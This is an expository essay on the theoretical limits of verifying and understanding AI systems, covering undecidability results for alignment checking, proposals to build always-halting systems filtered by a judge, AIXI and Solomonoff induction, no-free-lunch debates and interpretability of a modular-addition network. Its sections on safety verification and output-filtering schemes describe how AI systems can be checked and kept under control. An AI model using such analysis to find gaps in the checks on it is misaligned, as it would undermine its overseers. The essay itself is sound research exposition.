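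The gatekeeper can respond by refusing everything it cannot clear. Pérez-Acle proves that it needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, rather than a verdict on every program. Any such list will omit some safe programs. If the rulebook that defines the list is *n* bits long and never approves an unsafe program, it will leave out some safe program of about *n* bits. Shane Legg proved a related theorem about how complex a program must be to predict complex sequences.

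### Computers with finite memory

Turing's proof is about machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *M* bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ possible states. If it receives no outside input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever. So it either halts within 2ᴹ steps or never halts, and in principle we can find out which by running it for that long. All other questions about the behaviour of such a machine are decidable too.

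This is of little practical use because even a small memory has too many states to check. Three hundred bits can store only about 37 letters of text, but they have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, or about ten billion for every atom in the observable universe. A billion computers, each checking a billion states a second, would need more than 10⁶⁴ years to check them all.

But these figures only measure the time needed to check every state one by one. A countdown from the largest number that fits into 300 bits passes through all 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, yet the short proof above shows that it halts. Whether people can establish something about a large system depends much more on whether it has a structure that a proof can use than on its number of states.

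No method finds such a shortcut every time. Pérez-Acle proves that an algorithm can always decide whether a program obeys a rule that applies only to its first T steps. But any checker that is always right must spend close to T steps on some programs, about as long as it takes to run them.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, want designers to build AI systems that are certain to halt within a manageable number of steps. They suggest a limit such as 2⁸⁰, far below the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states of a computer with a million bits of memory. A billion computers could get through 2⁸⁰ states in two weeks.

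Their method is to start with parts that have a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. A layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so any finite stack of layers is certain to halt. Outputs can be checked with a *judge*, a function that returns true for acceptable outputs and false for the rest. If the network's input is always *L* bits long, someone could in principle run the judge on the output for each of the 2ᴸ possible inputs, but this would take far too long for a large network. It takes less computation to run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any it rejects with a harmless dummy, which still guarantees that every output of the combined system is acceptable by the judge's standard.

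Loops can remove this guarantee. A language model generates text until it produces a marker that ends the answer, and it might never produce one. An agent adds another loop by running the model repeatedly. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee with a step counter or another mechanism that forces the system into a final state after a limited time. They would limit the number of final states to around 32 so that human specialists could examine each one.

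Melo and colleagues say that a system which always halts may still be misaligned, and that in practice the hardest part is defining the judge. Guaranteed halting also doesn't make other questions about a program decidable. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run some Turing machine for *n* steps, and output 1 if the machine has halted by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program always halts, but to know whether it will ever output 1, we would have to know whether the Turing machine ever halts, which is the halting problem. Such questions become decidable only if the number of possible inputs is also finite, as it is in the fixed-size networks that Melo and colleagues describe.

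### Systems that rewrite themselves

In the June preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) answers Melo and colleagues with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem is about sentences in first-order logic, which use words such as "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". It implies that no algorithm can decide, for every such sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

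The proof relies on the halting problem. For any Turing machine, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run, from start to halt, as a grid of times and tape squares. Some finite grid satisfies the sentence if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could tell which sentences are true in some finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though the search may take far too long. But no algorithm can certify every safety rule across finite systems of every size. A system that rewrites itself might become any of these systems, so on this view restricting AI to finite machines doesn't solve the problem.

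That is a good objection to a universal checker, but Melo and colleagues want to build systems that come with their own proofs instead. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also doesn't prevent us from proving a particular claim about systems of every size, as we can for the countdown.

The preprint's other main theorem concerns a safety property and a fixed method by which programs rewrite themselves. If the method turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether its status as safe or unsafe will stay the same after the rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita proves this by applying Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

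The preprint concludes from this that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is narrow, not general. This doesn't follow, because the lack of a universal verifier doesn't rule out verifying a particular general intelligence.

Suppose the safety rule is that a program must answer every request and never answer 7. Every night, each program rewrites itself so that all its answers go up by one. A program that always answers 6 today is safe, but tomorrow it will be unsafe. The conditions of the theorem hold, so no algorithm can tell for every program whether its safety status will be the same tomorrow. But a program that always answers 8 today will answer 9 tomorrow and 10 the day after, so it is easy to prove that it will never answer 7, even though it never stops changing.

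The conclusion also depends on defining "general" to include unrestricted self-modification, as Gumbau Mezquita does. In the ordinary sense, a system could be general even if some part of it, such as a filter on its actions, stayed fixed. People are general in this sense, though they can't rewrite their brains however they like. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem may not apply if designers restrict the changes a system can make to itself, but expects such a system to be less able to improve itself. The preprint also acknowledges that self-modifying systems may in fact be safe.

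Gumbau Mezquita's claim about testing is better supported. For any finite set of tests fixed in advance, there is a program that passes all of them and misbehaves on some other input. The preprint extends this to every verifier that finishes in finite time, on the grounds that it can inspect only finitely many inputs. But a verifier can also read the code, which is how the proof about the countdown covers every input without trying any of them.

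### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Another argument of this kind appears to give human reasoners an advantage over machines. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025; in the proceedings of FORC 2026) proves that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, as the paper defines those terms.

The definitions here apply to systems that either answer a question or output "don't know". A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, however often it abstains. It is *trusted* if some group of people assume that it is accurate, whatever their reasons. It is a *human-level reasoning system* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. This last standard is very demanding because a system fails it if it has no chance of solving even one of these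 problems.

Panigrahy and Sharan consider the problem of deciding whether a program is *well-behaved*, meaning that it halts on every input. In the simplest version of their proof, A is an AI system that always halts and never acts at random. They describe a program that runs A on the program's own text. The program loops forever if A outputs "well-behaved" and halts if A outputs anything else, including "don't know".

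If A output "well-behaved", it would be wrong, so an accurate A never does. But then the program always halts, so it is well-behaved. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program halts, whereas A can't give the correct answer. A is therefore not a human-level reasoning system.

The full proof also covers systems that run forever on some questions or choose their answers partly at random. Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to other properties, such as whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that A does not enter one itself. In their version with a time limit, for any limit T there is a program for which people can give a short proof that it will not halt within T steps, but an accurate A has to output "don't know" about that program unless A itself runs for almost T steps.

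Allowing some error doesn't remove the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan consider systems that always finish and either abstain or give a probability within 0.25 of the true one. Every such system must abstain on some program that can be proved to halt with at least 99% probability.

The human advantage comes from assuming that A is accurate. If A makes mistakes, the human's proof fails, and the program may not halt. People who trust A don't need to understand how it works or reason better than it does. A second AI system that started from the same assumption could reach the same conclusion. Developers could extend A to solve this particular problem, but Panigrahy and Sharan could then write a new program aimed at the extended version.

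The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that human minds can do something no Turing machine can, because people can see the truth of statements that a given formal system can't prove. A common objection is that we can see such a statement is true only if we know the system is consistent, and we can't be certain that our own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that humans are superior to every AI system, and their construction can also be applied to a person.

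Suppose Alice is a mathematician who never makes a mistake, and her mind is computable. Someone writes a program that contains an exact simulation of her. The program shows the simulated Alice its own source code and gives her an hour to say whether it halts. If she answers "it halts", the program loops forever. If she gives any other answer, or none, it halts.

Alice can't correctly answer that the program halts, although her colleague Bob, who trusts her completely, can see that it does. Alice can follow Bob's reasoning, but if she gave his answer during that hour, the simulation would give it too, and she and the simulation would both be wrong. Alice is therefore not a human-level reasoner by Panigrahy and Sharan's definition.

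## Is there a short theory of general intelligence?

Even if no theorem prevents people from understanding a general intelligence, there may be too much of it to understand. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the scientific breakthroughs coming before the large-scale project. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compared the human mind to a Swiss army knife, a set of separate tools for separate problems. Salamon and colleagues asked in 2010 which view is closer to the truth. A theory of intelligence might be as compact as special relativity if McCarthy was right, but it would have to describe each tool separately if Cosmides and Tooby were.

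### Principles or special cases

The main evidence offered for a compact theory comes from evolution. If intelligence depends on a few principles, evolution should be able to increase it by adding more of the brain structures an animal already has. If it depends on many special cases, no simple change should help much, just as no simple edit turns the first half of the Manhattan phone book into the second half. Brain size does correlate with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in several groups, including octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates.

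Human abilities suggest that intelligence relies on more specialised tools. People are very good at seeing and navigating, which their ancestors needed to do, but struggle with long mental arithmetic. Some of the power of human culture comes from general ideas such as the scientific method, and some from particular inventions such as potato farming and Arabic numerals. By 2010, AI research had also advanced through both general methods for reasoning with probabilities and special tricks such as Google's formula for ranking web pages.

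Salamon and colleagues thought the evidence weakly favoured a compact theory. The argument from brain size is not very strong, because a bigger brain could improve many separate tools at once.

They also set out what to expect under each answer. If there is a compact theory, human-level AI should come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning. Neuroscientists should also understand why the brain works before anyone can copy a whole brain into a computer. AI systems beyond the human level should be much better than people at designing their successors, so progress from there might be sudden. If there is no such theory, progress should be gradual and come from more hardware, accumulated tricks and methods copied from the brain.

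### Predicting with every program

One candidate for a short theory dates from 1964, when Ray Solomonoff described a way to predict the next symbol in any sequence. His method gives every program that prints the symbols seen so far a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is the share of the total weight held by programs that print 1 next.

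Suppose the symbols so far are 101010 and there are only three programs to consider. A 7-bit program prints 1 forever. A 10-bit program prints 10 over and over. A 14-bit program prints 10 three times and then 0 forever. The 7-bit program is out because the second symbol was 0. The other two have weights of 1/1,024 and 1/16,384, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the probability that the next symbol is 1 is 16/17, or about 94%. If the next symbol is 0, only the 14-bit program is left, and the method predicts 0 from then on.

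*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) explains each program's weight as the probability of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. For any particular 10-bit program, this is 1 in 1,024. Solomonoff's method gives each sequence the probability that a computer would print it when running a program generated this way.

The full method, *Solomonoff induction*, uses every possible program, and it learns quickly. Suppose a 1,000-bit program is producing the sequence. The weights of all programs add up to at most 1 at the start, as long as no program is the beginning of another. Whenever the method gives the correct symbol a probability of half or less, programs holding at least half of the remaining weight drop out. The true program never drops out, so the total can't fall below that program's weight, 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The method can therefore make at most 1,000 such poor predictions,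 however long the sequence is.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Computing the weights requires determining which programs will eventually print another symbol and which will run forever without printing one, and no algorithm can do this for every program.

The guarantee about mistakes gives another proof that the method is not computable. If it were, we could write a program that runs the method at every step and prints whichever symbol the method rates as less likely. Suppose this program is 5,000 bits long. The method should then give the correct symbol a probability of half or less at most 5,000 times, but the program makes this happen at every step.

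### AIXI

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea from predicting to acting. He first set out the theory in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and called the agent AIXI. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. The programs now describe environments, so each takes the agent's actions as input and outputs the observations and rewards that follow.

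AIXI keeps every program that fits its history and weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length. It considers every plan, including plans that depend on later observations, and calculates the reward each would earn in each program's environment up to some time limit. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest weighted average reward, then repeats the process with the new observation.

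Suppose an agent has two levers and ten pulls left. The left lever has always given a reward of 1, and the agent has never tried the right one. Two programs fit this history. In a 10-bit program the right lever gives no reward, and in a 12-bit program it gives 3. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%.

With one pull left, AIXI would choose the left lever, because the right one is worth only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average. With ten pulls left, it tries the right lever first. If that pays nothing, the agent switches to the left lever and gets 9 in total. If it pays 3, the agent stays with it and gets 30. Trying the right lever therefore yields an average of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 30 = 13.2, compared with 10 for never trying it, so AIXI explores without a separate rule for curiosity.

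Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI is not computable. Hutter describes a version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and runs each for a limited time, but the work doubles with every extra bit of length. Even with a 300-bit limit, a single step would take far too long.

We can still learn something from a definition that no machine can carry out. Hutter points out that perfect chess would be trivial with unlimited computing power, but surviving in nature would not be, because nobody had defined that problem precisely. He offers AIXI as a definition, and it shows how a preference for simple explanations, learning from evidence, planning and exploration can all follow from one rule. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report that Hutter and Shane Legg co-wrote, calls this theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence "theoretically well understood".

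In terms of the four achievements, this is understanding the principles without a mechanism. Perfect chess also has a short definition: search the game to its end and play a move with the best guaranteed result. Deep Blue's team knew this definition but still had to work out how to build a machine that could beat Kasparov.

The definition also leaves the choice of programming language open. This choice affects AIXI's weights, because they depend on program length, which varies with the language. Researchers once conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), this is false, because with badly chosen weights it may never do so.

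In the lever example, this could happen if the language had a 5-bit program for a world where touching the right lever ends all rewards forever. That program would fit everything the agent has seen, and it would outweigh the 10-bit program by 32 to 1. AIXI would pull the left lever every time, so it would never discover that the right one was safe.

### How complex a good predictor must be

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asks whether a computable predictor could be simple and still nearly as powerful as Solomonoff's. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and he allows it unlimited time, memory and data. He proves that a computable predictor that learns every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of about *n*.

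The proof again uses a program that prints the opposite of whatever a predictor guesses. For example, if the predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat, the program prints 1, then 0, then 1 again. The predictor is therefore wrong at every step of the very simple sequence 101010….

The same trick works against any computable predictor. The contrary program is only a few lines longer than the predictor, so the sequence it prints can't be much more complex than the predictor. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this sequence must be more complex than *n*, because the predictor never learns it. The predictor's own complexity must then be at least *n*, minus those few extra lines.

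Predictors this powerful exist. One runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side and predicts from those that match the data. It has to contain the number of these programs that print forever. No algorithm can compute this number for every *n*, but it can be written in about *n* bits.

Legg also proves that mathematicians cannot identify such predictors by proof once *n* is large enough. For any consistent formal system that can express the claim, there is a limit on *n* above which the system cannot prove of any particular predictor that it learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. The proof resembles Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem.

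Suppose the system had such a proof for *n* = 1 billion. We could write a short program that searches all possible proofs, stops at the first one that establishes this for some predictor, and prints that predictor. The program would need only the rules of the system and the number one billion, which can be written in about 30 bits. It would therefore be a short description of the predictor. But by the earlier theorem, the predictor has no description much shorter than a billion bits, so the system cannot have such a proof. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language, the limit on *n* is around 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of plain text.

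Legg concluded that "elegant and highly general constructive theories of prediction simply do not exist", and that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. However, this result depends on requiring a predictor to learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity, and the sequences that make this requirement so hard to meet are extremely slow to compute.

Legg himself proves that a single simple predictor can learn any sequence for which some program prints the *n*th symbol within 2ⁿ steps. For the hundredth symbol, that is already about 10³⁰ steps. This predictor is useless in practice because it takes exponential time too. But the theorem doesn't rule out a short program that quickly learns to predict the sorts of things that happen on Earth. Legg says a more realistic theory would have to limit the resources of both the predictors and the programs that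 produce the sequences, which is much harder to analyse.

A predictor can also get its complexity from data. A short learning program that reads a library and stores what it learns may become a very complex predictor, even though people only wrote the short program. And despite the theorem about proofs, people can still test a predictor or prove something less ambitious about it.

### No free lunch

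The *no-free-lunch theorems*, from the 1990s, look even worse for general intelligence. They show that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than random guessing.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But about 288 quintillion rules fit these three examples, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. For example, the rule that turns *x* into *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), starting again from 0 after 18, fits all three examples but turns 0 into 9.

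Experience with earlier problems doesn't remove the difficulty, because the next problem might be unlike all of them. Evolution doesn't remove it either. Suppose the first creatures followed every possible rule in equal numbers, and only those that answered each day's question correctly survived. After three days, the survivors would do no better than chance on a new question.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues use the theorems to argue that truly general AI is not feasible. They don't think humans are general either, and say Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. They report the reply of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that brains can learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. They answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle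 only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

This is true, but almost all of those functions are noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that a typical random dataset has no description much shorter than itself, so there is nothing in it to learn. But they used trained networks to compress the correct answers in several real datasets far more than would be possible if the answers were random.

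They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and trained networks designed for vision on them. The networks still learned patterns that held for new cases. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave higher probabilities to number sequences with short descriptions, and even untrained language models with random weights did the same.

The theorems therefore do not rule out a method that works well across the problems people face. Salamon and colleagues also conclude that if one kind of intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must have some regularity in common. A theory of general intelligence would then be partly a theory of what the world is like.

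A learner still needs some preference between rules before it sees any data. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a preference for short programs that can look up everything the learner already knows. They think evolution could start because molecules form simple arrangements more often than complicated ones, so some rules were more common than others among the first creatures.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a specialist will usually beat a generalist with the same resources. This may well be right, but a general intelligence only has to learn and reach goals across a wide range of tasks, not be the best at everything.

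### One algorithm or many gadgets

The psychologist Steven Pinker denies that there is a general ability for a theory to explain. In his essay in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), he defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that the future holds no "wonder algorithm", "just better and better gadgets". He adds that no logician has said what an ideal general intelligence would do.

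Hutter had done so 22 years earlier. AIXI even fits Pinker's definition, since its goal comes from outside, as a reward, and it chooses actions by the same rule whatever the goal and environment. Pinker could fairly answer that a calculation over every possible program is the sort of magic he objects to. His claim is more plausible as one about machines that people could build.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, replied that a simulation of Einstein's brain running a thousand times faster would clearly count as superintelligent. Pinker answered that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein", citing Einstein's views on world government. In a second exchange, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson imagines a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about the computer and asks why anyone would combine difficult calculations, music and letters to friends in one device. Each of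 these did take a lot of separate work, but one general mechanism turned out to handle them all.

AI systems have since moved in the direction Aaronson expected. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements of the most advanced models, including writing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Such a broad range of abilities is hard to describe as a collection of gadgets, but a general mechanism may still be very complicated.

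Eliezer Yudkowsky used to emphasise this complexity. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he wrote that intelligence is "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He compared the mind to a body, whose organs do different jobs and depend on one another. He blamed the failures of AI research on "physics envy", the hope that a single simple idea would explain everything, and pointed out that knowing a bicycle is made of atoms doesn't tell anyone how to build one.

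In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people can understand intelligence. Scientists have often been wrong to call something permanently mysterious. In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin still thought living things needed a "vital principle". Intelligence also has regularities. The same genes that gave people brains able to make stone axes also let them invent nuclear reactors, without a separate brain region for reactors. Some people with amnesia repeat the same joke word for word, which suggests a stable calculation produces it. Researchers have already made progress too, since Solomonoff's weights define precisely what it means for one hypothesis to be simpler than another.

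The argument from stone axes is the most persuasive of these, because it shows that the brain uses much of the same machinery for very different tasks, but not that the machinery is simple. The record of past mysteries is less helpful, since people can be wrong about many things they thought couldn't be explained and still be right about another.

Yudkowsky's two positions are also compatible. A set of principles can be large and still understandable, as anatomy is. In 2002 he argued against searching for a single key to intelligence and recommended "sufficiently complex explanations" instead.

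The forum post *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that a single principle underlies general intelligence. It compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, which a system either has or lacks, and to probability theory, which follows from a few simple requirements for sound reasoning. These examples show that a simple principle can produce many different abilities. But a Turing-complete machine may be far too slow to be useful, and a mind has to act in time, so a theory of what makes a mind efficient could be much more complicated than a theory of what makes it universal.

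### A short recipe

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex, and that researchers should build in only general methods for acquiring them. As Ebtekar and colleagues quote him, "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". For example, researchers used to design by hand the features that an image-recognition program should look for. Networks built on only a few general assumptions about images then did much better, and networks with even weaker assumptions have since largely replaced them.

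Developers train a language model in a similar way. The network reads some text and gives a probability to each possible next token. The penalty depends on the probability it gave to the actual next token, and is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4 and three bits for 1/8. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this penalty. By the same measure, Solomonoff induction's total penalty would be at most 1,000 bits on a sequence that a 1,000-bit program produces, however long the sequence is.

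The training recipe is short, but it produces a network with billions of weights, and people can follow it without fully knowing why it works. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that standard statistical theory can guarantee either that a method won't mistake accidents in its training data for patterns or that it won't miss the real patterns, but not both. They suspect that large networks do well on new problems because these networks roughly approximate Solomonoff induction.

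There is some evidence that large neural networks favour simple functions. In one result, a disproportionately large share of a big network's possible settings produce functions that a small network could also compute. If we picked settings at random until we found some that fitted the data, we would therefore probably get a fairly simple function. Nobody yet knows whether this preference extends to short programs in general, or how much it explains about the training methods that developers actually use.

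Salamon and colleagues expected that if a few principles lay behind intelligence, people might be able to build transparent machines. Goldblum and colleagues note that one general design, the transformer, can now do jobs that used to need many specialised ones. A compact theory would lead us to expect this, but large networks are still black boxes, and their progress has depended heavily on hardware and accumulated improvements. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, and that most gains in algorithmic efficiency came from many small changes.

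Evolution by natural selection is also a short theory that accounts for complicated things. It explains why animals' organs suit their way of life, but nobody could work out from it how a kidney filters blood. Similarly, developers could use the same recipe to train one network on French novels and another on weather records. To find out what either network had learned, they would have to study its weights or its behaviour.

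## How short can an accurate explanation of a trained network be?

A trained network's weights are a perfectly accurate description of it, but there may be billions of them, and an explanation that a person can use has to be much shorter. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people can't shorten the description enough without losing accuracy. He makes two claims about advanced AI systems. *Unexplainability* means that for some decisions, nobody can give an explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. *Incomprehensibility* means that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation. The two claims are almost equivalent, but he supports unexplainability mainly with an argument about the size of explanations, and incomprehensibility with one about the limits of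 human minds.

### A copy of the model

Yampolskiy imagines a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred facts and every weight would produce "just a copy" of the network and explain nothing. Giving only the one or two most important facts would be inaccurate, he says, because the others also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

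Yampolskiy generalises this by comparing explanation to lossless compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the model but keep everything relevant to the decision. No lossless method can shorten every string of digits, because there are too few shorter strings to assign a different one to each. An AI system could make only decisions it can explain, but he points out that it would then sometimes have to pass over better ones.

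The counting argument proves that some strings have no shorter form, but not that an AI system's decisions are among them. A fact can also contribute to a decision without being needed to explain it. Suppose the mortgage system adds up points and refuses anyone whose total is below zero. An applicant gets 6 points for her income and loses 15 for missed payments, and the other 98 facts together can add or subtract at most 8. Her total can't be higher than 6 − 15 + 8 = −1, so the system will refuse her whatever the other facts are. An explanation that cites only her income, her missed payments and the limit of 8 is short and completely accurate.

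If her missed payments had lowered her score by only 5 points, it would have been one point above zero before the system counted the other 98 facts, and an accurate explanation might have needed dozens of them. Yampolskiy is therefore probably right that some decisions have no short and accurate explanation, but we can't tell from his argument how many.

The length of an accurate explanation also depends on which cases it has to cover. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies a program that recognises handwritten digits from sixteen blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven of the blocks are enough to determine the program's answer on each of 510 test images, but fifteen are necessary over all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. An explanation that uses only those eleven blocks can therefore be right about every test image and wrong about untested ones.

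We accept explanations of other complicated things that are accurate about only some of their properties. A mechanic can explain that an engine stalled because of a blocked fuel filter and leave out nearly every other fact about the engine. Li (2026) points out in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that physicists can predict how a gas will expand without tracking each particle. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, but halving its volume at a constant temperature will roughly double its pressure. The question for a trained network is how accurate an explanation of a given length can be, and about which of the network's properties.

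Yampolskiy illustrates incomprehensibility with a chess program that sacrifices its queen and justifies this by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. The full justification is a single line of play if the opponent has only one legal reply each time, but 3¹¹ = 177,147 lines if the opponent has three. He is right that a proof can be correct but too long for anyone to survey, though players can often shorten one by grouping the lines, for example by noticing that the king can never leave the corner.

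His other arguments are weaker. He expects people to be unable to understand ideas that would require an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ compares people and doesn't measure the difficulty of ideas. He also maps decisions onto mathematical statements and concludes from Gödel's theorem that some decisions can't be explained. He accepts that this mapping might not preserve the decisions' meaning. Any decision a computer has reached has a finite record of the steps that led to it. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out that record, though people may be unable to read it.

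### The automaton as its own description

The mathematician John von Neumann suggested in a 1948 lecture that some things may have no description simpler than themselves. A triangle is easy to define in words, but people also recognise crooked triangles, triangles marked only by their corners, and countless other likenesses between shapes, and he doubted anyone could write down everything this involves. He thought the simplest description of what the visual brain does might be a diagram of its connections. If the same is true of large trained networks, nobody will find a short, accurate explanation of one.

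We may never be able to prove that a particular network has high Kolmogorov complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in the early 1970s that for any formal system meeting certain conditions, there is a number *c* such that the system can't prove that the Kolmogorov complexity K(*x*) of any particular string *x* exceeds *c*. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) gives the conditions: the system must be consistent and include basic arithmetic, and an algorithm must be able to list its theorems.

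The proof works like Legg's for predictors. Suppose a system whose rules take up 5,000 bits could prove that some string has a complexity greater than a million bits. A short program could then search for such a proof and print the string, so the string would have a short description. The system could also prove that the string has this short description, by working through the program's run, so it would be inconsistent.

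*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) estimates that the limit is at most about 100,000 bits for most natural choices of system and programming language. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity greater than that, but the usual axioms of arithmetic or set theory can't prove this for any particular record.

*Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) describes how to approach K(*x*) from above by running all programs shorter than *x* for more and more steps and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed *x* so far. This length eventually reaches K(*x*), but there is no general way to tell when it has. So a team that spends ten years looking for a short description of a network without finding one can't conclude that none exists.

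This gives little reason to expect a short explanation, because most long strings have no short description. The theorem also applies only when programs have unlimited running time. If we limited programs to a billion steps, we could in principle try every candidate up to a given length, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ 1,000-bit candidates.

### A network that adds on a clock

Researchers have explained some small networks almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one to add *modulo 113*, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly.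 Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is 60° past a full turn, so 9 + 5 comes to 2 o'clock. The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores the sine and cosine of each one, and combines them in a way that matches two identities from school trigonometry:

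cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 9 and 5 o'clock, the first identity gives 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°. The network then scores each possible answer, at angle *z*, by computing cos(*x* + *y* − *z*) with another identity of the same kind. The score is highest, at 1, when *z* is the same angle as *x* + *y*.

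The network uses five clock hands that turn at different speeds, because one hand would not clearly separate the right answer from its neighbours. Each increase of 1 moves the hands by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps, where a full turn is 113 steps. An answer that is 8 too high is off by 112 steps on the first hand, one step short of a full turn, so it scores 0.998 there. On the second hand, the same answer is almost on the opposite side of the circle and scores −0.99. If all five hands count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4.

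Nanda and colleagues checked their explanation by changing the network to match it. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and replacing those scores with the formula's values slightly reduced the network's error. Removing any of the five hands increased the error, while removing everything else reduced it. Of the 512 units in the main layer, 433 work largely with a single hand, and replacing all 433 with simple formulas didn't change the accuracy.

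The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues follow the mechanism as it developed, which test scores did not show. They measured how well the network did with only the five hands, and with everything except them. The mechanism grew steadily between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass through the data, while performance on new pairs hardly changed. The sudden improvement on new pairs came later, as training removed what the network had memorised.

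This case shows what is wrong with treating explanation as lossless compression. The network has about 227,000 weights, but the program that trained it is a few pages long. Running that program again on the same kind of machine, with the same starting numbers, should produce exactly the same weights. The program is therefore a short and perfectly accurate description of the network, yet it doesn't mention angles. The trigonometric explanation is less accurate, since it leaves 5% of the variation unexplained, but it shows how the network adds.

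Other networks do not always solve the problem in the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found different mechanisms when they changed the training settings, and that some simple networks used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. It proposes that all these networks use a single abstract algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers presented as pictures. Part of an explanation can therefore apply to more than one network, which saves a lot of work.

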